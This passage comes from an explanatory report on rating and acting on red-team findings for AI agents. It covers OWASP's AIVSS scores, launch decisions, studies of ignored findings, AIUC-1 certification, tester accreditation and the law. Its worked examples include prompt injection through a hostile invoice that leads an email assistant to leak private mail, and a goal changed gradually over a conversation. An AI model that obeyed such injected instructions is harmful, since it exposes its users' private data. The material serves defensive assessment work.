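- memory that lasts between sessions
- taking on different identities or permissions
- working with other agents
- changing its own instructions, tools or code

Let *C* be the CVSS score and *F* the total for the ten features. The points added are

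*U* = (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

where *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it works, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The final score is

AIVSS = (*C* + *U*) × *M*

where *M* is 1 if the safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. Scores from 4 to 6.9 are medium, from 7 to 8.9 high, and from 9 upwards critical, as in CVSS.

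In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes a long-running assistant's goal through conversation until the assistant gives inaccurate results. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten features add up to 6.5, partly because the assistant remembers earlier sessions and can update its own goals. The formula adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, for a final score of 7.1. OWASP concludes that when the added points outweigh the original score, the vendor should restrict the agent, because patching the technical flaw alone would do little.

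| OWASP's example | CVSS score | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 (low) | 7.1 (high) |
| Several agents keep missing or incorrect logs | 5.3 (medium) | 8.3 (high) |
| An employee corrupts the documents an agent relies on | 5.8 (medium) | 8.9 (high) |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 (medium) | 9.2 (critical) |
| An attacker uses an agent to infect internal systems | 9.4 (critical) | 9.9 (critical) |

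The water example is a good argument for AIVSS. A flaw that lets someone shut off a city's water deserves more than a medium rating, and AIVSS corrects the low score by factoring in what the agent can do unsupervised.

AIVSS is less helpful for deciding what to fix first. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS spreads the findings across all four severity bands, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The examples assume weak safeguards, so a real product's findings might be more spread out. OWASP tells assessors not to rank findings by decimals within a band, so a product team with seven critical findings can't use the scores to order them.

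The final score also depends heavily on the assessor's opinion of the safeguards. Suppose the finding about the hostile invoice has a CVSS score of 7.0. The email assistant might get a full point each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably, and half a point each for its limited tools and partly visible reasoning. That total of 4 would give it an AIVSS score of 8.2. This rates as high, one level below the testers' rating on the scale in OWASP's red-teaming guide, so a report needs to name its scale.

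If the vendor then requires approval for every message and nothing else changes, the feature total drops to 3 and the score to 7.9. If the assessor also decides that the safeguards are now strong, the score drops to 5.3, so most of the improvement comes from that decision.

No finding with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, and none with partial safeguards can score above 8.3. A vendor that blocks a launch only for high or critical findings could clear all of them by persuading the assessor that its safeguards are strong. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming safeguards are weak unless the assessor can show they work under realistic conditions. It describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report their experience.

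AIVSS has other weaknesses. It adds points for unpredictable behaviour, so an attack that works one time in fifty could score higher than an otherwise identical attack that works every time. It also counts some risks twice. In the example about infecting internal systems, the agent's connections to those systems raise the CVSS score and also add points among the ten features.

The scheme is also a poor fit for failures without an attacker. A summary that turns a client's refusal into an acceptance doesn't fit naturally into any of OWASP's ten categories of agent risk, so the email vendor would need another way to rate that finding. OWASP's team is also working on a decision tree for AI risks, based on an existing method called SSVC, which would give assessors an action instead of a number.

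### From a finding to a launch decision

At Microsoft, the AI Red Team identifies risks and the product teams fix them. Engineers who know the code therefore make the repairs, and testers do not assess their own fixes. The split can also delay the fix for a serious finding, because the two teams have different priorities, so someone with authority over the launch has to take responsibility for the finding.

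The engineers need the whole finding, including the traces and the versions. A product leader mainly needs to know what could happen to customers and what each possible response would cost. For the hostile invoice, the choices might look like this:

| Decision | Effect on the launch | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The full assistant launches two weeks late, with approval for every message | Users may approve messages without reading them |
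| Limit | The assistant launches on time but cannot send mail | Hostile emails can distort summaries, and data may still leave through links or images |
| Delay | The launch waits until the supplier improves the model | None while customers do not have the feature |
| Launch as planned | The full assistant launches on time | A stranger can take private mail |

Launching as planned is hard to defend. If the launch date matters, limiting the assistant is a sensible choice because it keeps the feature most customers want and removes the easiest way to steal their mail. Waiting for the supplier to release a better model is less cautious than it sounds, because the vendor can't control when that model will arrive or whether it will resist this attack.

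Risk leaders need to know which risks will remain at launch, but they don't need to read every trace. OWASP proposes a governance board that includes the heads of security, legal, risk and privacy, and someone responsible for the business. The board decides which kinds of agent the company permits and what safeguards each kind must have. A separate committee classifies each system as high, moderate or low risk, and a small release committee approves high-risk agents before they go live.

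Three groups would be too many for a small company, but it is important that someone outside the product team can refuse a launch, because a manager who has promised customers a date is poorly placed to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

OWASP wants companies to add findings to the register they use for other business risks. They can then reduce a risk, transfer it, accept it within an agreed limit, or avoid it by changing the design. If a risk leader at the email vendor accepts that users may approve hostile messages, the register should record who made the decision, what evidence they had and what would cause the decision to be reconsidered. OWASP's own triggers for reassessment include new tools or models, newly discovered kinds of attack and scheduled reviews. OWASP also asks assessors to consider how components might interact, which could reveal a combination of modest flaws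 like the one behind SearchLeak.

Summaries for senior managers can easily mislead. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because a step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. Average severity might fall from 8 to 5 only because testers reported a dozen minor problems, while a leak of private mail remained unfixed. Listing every unresolved critical and high finding by name would be safer.

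### Where findings stall

How well this works depends on how companies treat their testers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and coded the transcripts for common themes. The interviewees included testers employed by technology companies, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and five university researchers.

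Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed release date. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the system's defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later.

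Another contractor's team found that it could pause sensors linked to an AI system for predicting the weather. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. According to the tester, the defenders could not fix the flaw because it came from the system's architecture. Interrupting weather sensors might be a good reason to halt a test, and the study does not include the leaders' account. But someone would still have needed to take responsibility for the flaw after the attacks ended.

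Ren and colleagues call this refusal to make costly changes "organizational resistance". They also describe companies that fix only enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would aim to be the second least compliant on AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. At a social media company, four colleagues each checked a chatbot against their own list of sensitive keywords and discussed only those words. Neither approach encourages teams to investigate unexpected failures.

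A tester's standing may affect whether product teams take the findings seriously. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Several participants had to propose fixes as well as find faults, so their companies did not separate the two jobs in the way Microsoft describes. Engineers may welcome a report that includes a fix, but one researcher warned that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for weaknesses the developers already expect, which makes their attacks less creative.

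Singh and colleagues carried out 26 interviews, observed three public red-teaming events, and found that companies rarely told contracted testers what they had done about the testers' findings. One tester, David, learned that the developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters and that the content policy might also change, but he never found out whether either had happened. Without that information, testers can't check any fixes or learn which of their findings were useful.

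Some delays have better reasons. Paras explained that a company cannot base policy on one example. Colleagues look for similar failures and check whether they fit a known type of harm. If they don't, somebody has to define a new category, which he called an "excruciatingly long and drawn-out process". The company then has to measure the problem, and work on one problem delays work on others. If a finding already included repeated runs and reworded attacks, colleagues would have fewer doubts about it.

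Repairs can also create new problems. Another interviewee, Zhì, said that flaws in models, unlike those in ordinary software, have no "definitive patch." For example, to make image generators show a wider range of people, some developers add terms such as "female" or "Black" to users' requests for pictures of doctors. Singh and colleagues link this kind of repair to the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Testers who checked only for the original problem would have missed the new one.

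Confidentiality agreements can keep a finding from the vendor as well as from the public. Contracted testers often chose not to discuss a safety issue with the client because they might later want to write about it and feared that doing so would then break the agreement. The email vendor could reduce this problem by stating in the contract what testers may publish and when.

Both studies give believable accounts of how findings get ignored, but they can't establish how often this happens. Neither used a random sample, and people with frustrating stories may be more eager to tell them. More than half of the participants in the Chinese study had less than a year's experience, and most could describe their leaders' motives only as subordinates. The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote date from 2023 and often concern general-purpose models, so practice at SaaS companies today may differ.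 Neither study checked interviewees' accounts against company repair records, so we don't know how many ignored findings later harmed customers.

Based on their interviews, Ren and colleagues recommend involving testers from the beginning, which the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends too. They also want testers to learn more about users. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague answers such as "teenagers". A tester who can't say who will be hurt will struggle to persuade a product leader to delay a launch.

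Outside requirements may also help, because a product director cannot overrule them as they can a tester. An engineer who tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes said that its early results fell short of Apple's App Store standard, which put pressure on the team. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

With little effort, the email vendor could agree before testing which results will block the launch, reserve engineers' time for repairs, and give testers a written answer to every finding. These steps address the problems interviewees described, but neither study tested whether they work.

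### What customers and the public are told

Customers usually learn much less than the product team. Salesforce's public summary of its Agentforce test gives the scope but not the findings, and Microsoft described how well Copilot Cowork resisted attacks but gave no figures. Companies in Singapore's trials could keep their results confidential. Vendors may give large customers more detail in documents that outsiders can't see.

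The law may not fill this gap. Singh and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose information about their adversarial testing. That requirement may cover the company that supplies the email assistant's model, but a customer would not learn from the disclosure whether the assistant can forward private mail.

The main argument for publishing results is that outsiders otherwise can't judge whether the company acted on them. Singh and colleagues want companies to disclose their findings, measure the problems and reduce them, and argue that the public, regulators, auditors and courts should assess whether a company has done enough. Published results would also let buyers compare products without relying only on vendors' assurances.

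Companies have strong reasons not to be the first to publish their red-teaming findings. Ren and colleagues note that companies risk damaging their reputations, and found that academic testers communicated their findings to regulators while companies tended to avoid scrutiny. A vendor that published ten serious findings could look more dangerous than a competitor that had tested nothing. This is an argument for requiring all vendors to report their findings, since companies that are open about their flaws would then be at less of a disadvantage.

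Vendors also have good reasons to withhold some material. Confidentiality keeps unrepaired flaws from attackers and lets a vendor show outsiders an unfinished product. Raw figures can also mislead. Singh and colleagues warn that the failure rate in red-teaming data does not necessarily represent ordinary use, because testers go looking for failures. If customers judged products by the number of findings, a vendor might hire less capable testers or press them to describe problems more gently.

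A vendor can still publish a short summary once it has fixed the problems. The summary could list the version tested, the testers' access, the time they spent, the number of findings at each severity level, and how many of the fixes passed a retest. Customers would need to interpret it carefully, but they could distinguish a week of expert testing from an afternoon spent trying old jailbreaks.

The case for disclosing the remaining risk is strongest when customers can act on it. If the email vendor tells them that a hurried user might approve a hostile message, a law firm can switch off sending for the partners who handle its most sensitive cases, while a florist may decide that the convenience is worth the risk. If the vendor doesn't tell them, it accepts on behalf of both the risk that a stranger will read their mail.

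## Certificates for AI products and accreditation for testers

Customers who can't see a vendor's test results may look for a certificate instead. A product certificate records that somebody checked the product against a published list of requirements. Accreditation is for the testers, who have to show another organisation that they have the skills and procedures for a particular kind of work.

Organisations that certify companies can themselves be accredited. For example, BSI (2025) announced that the UK's national accreditation service had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

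If the email vendor hires an accredited tester, its customers learn about the tester but don't yet know anything more about the assistant. They can learn more about the assistant from a product certificate if they know what it covers.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also has an insurance business. AIUC included the July 2026 version of the standard's requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

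Several parties share the work:

| Part | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The vendor | Before deploying a change that needs formal approval |
| Technical tests of the agent | AIUC | At least every three months |
| Audit of policies and controls | An auditor accredited by AIUC | Every year |
| Decision on the certificate | AIUC | After reviewing the tests and the audit |

The technical tests cover attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, harmful output, invented facts, answers outside the product's purpose, unauthorised use of tools, and any other serious risks on the vendor's list. The auditor examines the organisation around the agent. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for this work, auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

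The compliance firm Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). BSI now performs the audits too (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps close them. It then runs the technical tests, and the auditor completes the process.

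AIUC-1 requires the vendor's own staff to test a feature before customers get it, record the results, assess the problems they find and get approval from whoever is accountable. It does not require an outsider to test the feature before then. Schellman describes AIUC's tests as an evaluation of the agent's performance in production. The email vendor could therefore launch its assistant after internal testing alone and apply for a certificate later.

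A new model, a major rewrite of the system prompt or the removal of a filter requires formal approval and therefore another internal test, but the next outside test might be almost three months away. For other changes, AIUC suggests requiring approval when performance on the vendor's evaluations changes by 10%. That threshold could miss a rare but serious failure. If an assistant began forwarding private mail in 2% of attacks, up from none, its overall score might barely change.

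Some of the safeguards that matter most to the email vendor are optional or lack a dedicated test. The standard requires limits on which tools an agent can use and how often, but AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control. A certified assistant might therefore send email without a person's approval.

Vendors must also keep customers' data apart, but none of the quarterly third-party tests specifically covers leaks between customers, though Schellman lists data leakage among the risks that AIUC tests. A buyer should ask whether the testers tried to reach one customer's mail from another customer's account.

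### What Intercom and UiPath say AIUC tested

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, announced certification for its AI agent, Fin, in December 2025. According to Intercom, certification involves independent audits and quarterly adversarial testing across more than a thousand risk scenarios. The announcement gives no results for Fin.

UiPath sells software that automates office work. In March 2026, UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reported that evaluators and red-teamers had used more than 2,000 risk scenarios to test the company's agents, its Autopilot assistant and its tool for extracting information from documents. Schellman audited the policies and safeguards. UiPath does not say how many scenarios produced a failure, how serious the failures were or what its engineers changed.

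The scenarios provide only limited evidence about any one risk in any one product. UiPath names five risks: hallucination, tool misuse, data leakage, prompt injection and inappropriate content. If the testers had spread 2,000 scenarios evenly over three products and five risks, each combination would have had about 133. Even if all 133 passed and were independent random examples of use, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 2.2%. An attacker who chose inputs deliberately might succeed far more often.

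Testing under the standard evidently produces failure rates, since ElevenLabs, a company with certified voice agents, lists pass and fail rates for each risk category among the standard's benefits. Its own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories, an average of about 417 per category. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company gets an audit report with the evaluation results and a badge it can display publicly. Customers should ask for the report, because the badge doesn't show whether an agent passed easily or barely.

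In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer of the email assistant would learn little about version 2.4 with the sending tool from a report on version 2.3 without it.

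Intercom tells customers that the certificate independently validates its AI systems as "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". Buyers should rely instead on AIUC's more careful account. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that the institution using an agent remains accountable for it.

### Singapore's accreditation programme for testers

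A vendor choosing a tester has to judge the firm before there are any results to read. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation created its AI Tester Accreditation Programme to help with this. EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, reported the announcement on 18 May and said the foundation created the programme because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm.

The programme builds on the Sandbox that paired software makers with outside testers. The programme launched on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. At least four had tested products in Singapore's earlier trials. That experience is relevant, but outsiders can't use the trials to compare how well the firms find flaws, because participants could keep their results confidential.

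AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, sets out the criteria. The foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can deliver the services it advertises. Firms must show a commitment to doing business in Singapore, which has more to do with developing the local industry than with skill at finding flaws.

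Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal. Firms pay no fee, so the foundation has no direct financial reason to approve a weak applicant, though it does want the number of testing firms to grow.

The 12-month accreditation applies to the testing firm, not to the products it tests. The foundation warns that an assessment covers only the agreed scope at the time of testing, not later changes. If the email vendor changed its model a week after a successful test, the result would be out of date even though the tester was still accredited.

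An assessment also excludes integrations with other companies' systems, differences between deployments, and risks that emerge later. Excluding integrations is a serious limit for SaaS products, because customers routinely connect them to other services. A tester might find no way to extract data from the email assistant on its own, but a law firm might then connect it to a document store that the tester never saw. The foundation leaves the remaining risk with the organisation that buys the test.

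According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), a firm's accreditation covers specific testing skills, so a firm accredited to check for invented facts isn't necessarily qualified to attack an agent. Buyers of agent tests in particular should check which skills a firm is accredited for, because the published criteria mention IMDA's kit for LLM applications, which leaves out agents. IMDA released a separate kit for agents only on the day the accreditation programme launched.

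The new kit fills much of the gap in IMDA's earlier guidance. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions.

CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched its own scheme in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST assesses a provider's expertise, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Providers must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. The scheme covers the whole system, including retrieval, memory, tools and other software that the AI's output can affect.

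CREST's scheme therefore seems the better guide when the email vendor is mainly worried about a stranger stealing mail. If the main worry is misleading summaries, a firm that Singapore has accredited for testing accuracy may be more suitable. Neither scheme replaces the detailed questions in OWASP's provider criteria, because an accredited firm can still assign an inexperienced tester or agree to too narrow a scope.

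### When the vendor pays the tester

The vendor usually pays for its own assessment and sets the scope, so it can leave out its riskiest feature. Testers who want to be hired again also have a reason to avoid upsetting the vendor. Even a truthful report can mislead if it states that the assistant resisted every attack but omits that the testers had no access to the assistant's tool for sending messages.

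Zeltser finds both problems in AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor has wide discretion over which parts of its product to submit. The vendor also chooses its auditor from those AIUC has accredited. He notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, the older reports on security controls that many SaaS vendors give their customers.

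AIUC is unusual in that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Zeltser, Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

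The preparation adds another conflict because AIUC helps a vendor fix its safeguards and then tests them, so a poor result could reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Microsoft avoids this by having product teams make the repairs its red team calls for. Intercom and UiPath also describe themselves as founding technical contributors to AIUC-1. Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

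AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), chief executive Rune Kvist says insurers can require safeguards and charge less for safer products, much as they do for cars with airbags. If the price of cover depends on the test results, a vendor has a financial reason to fix more than the minimum.

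LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that companies developing the most advanced models have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. AIUC's scheme, by contrast, is voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes the price or the tests can go without it.

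The strength of this restraint depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business, including contingent commission, which usually depends on how profitable the policies are. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it also has an interest in the subject.

Suppose the tests miss a flaw that creates a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. An insurer that bears the whole loss faces an expected cost of $20,000 and should be willing to spend up to that much on finding the flaw. A firm that earns commission has less reason to check the tests because it might lose only part of its bonus, though the insurer could stop working with it after too many claims.

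Insurance also works poorly for harm that nobody notices. If a stranger copied a law firm's mail through the assistant, the firm might never make a claim, so the insurer would lose no money and wouldn't learn about the problem. An invented refund policy is easier to insure against, because a customer will complain and somebody can calculate the loss.

Separate audits help with part of the problem. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant, so it does not audit its own work. But the auditor examines controls, while AIUC still runs the attacks. This does prevent vendors from looking for a lenient tester, although they can still look for a lenient auditor.

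Accreditation can restrain certifiers as well. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards) sets rules for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing. An outside accreditation body can check whether they follow those rules. This restraint is weaker for AIUC-1 because AIUC accredits its own auditors and issues the standard on its own authority.

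To its credit, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". Publishing results would do more to answer the criticism, because a buyer who sees only a badge has to trust everyone involved. A record that an assistant tried to send mail 41 times in 300 attacks, and that the server blocked every attempt, is useful no matter who paid for it.

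The email vendor can reduce the problem in its own contract. It could pay the same fee whatever the result, have someone outside the product team hire the tester, and let the tester state in the report which access requests the vendor refused.

### What the law requires

Most of this testing is voluntary. EU and US federal law generally don't require companies to have an outside firm red-team an ordinary SaaS feature, such as an email summariser, before launch.

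Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate to the risk. A vendor whose assistant reads customers' mail would find it hard to argue that testing was inappropriate, but the regulation doesn't require red-teaming or an outside tester.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and the classification depends mainly on how people use them. A tool that scores job candidates, like the one MIND Interview entered in Singapore's pilot, would probably count as high-risk if its maker sold it in the EU, while a summariser normally would not.

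Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before they go on the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires these systems to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, which may make it hard for a vendor to tell how much testing is enough.

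Providers must also complete a conformity assessment and register the system before selling it, as Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* notes. For recruitment tools and most other stand-alone uses, providers can do this assessment themselves. Even a high-risk SaaS product may therefore lawfully reach customers before any outside tester has attacked it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A vendor of hiring software has time to prepare, but its customers may ask for evidence much sooner.

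Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitment doesn't apply to SaaS vendors in general. If the email vendor rents its model from one of these companies, it might learn something from the audit about how carefully that company manages risk, but it would still have to test its own permission checks and mail server.
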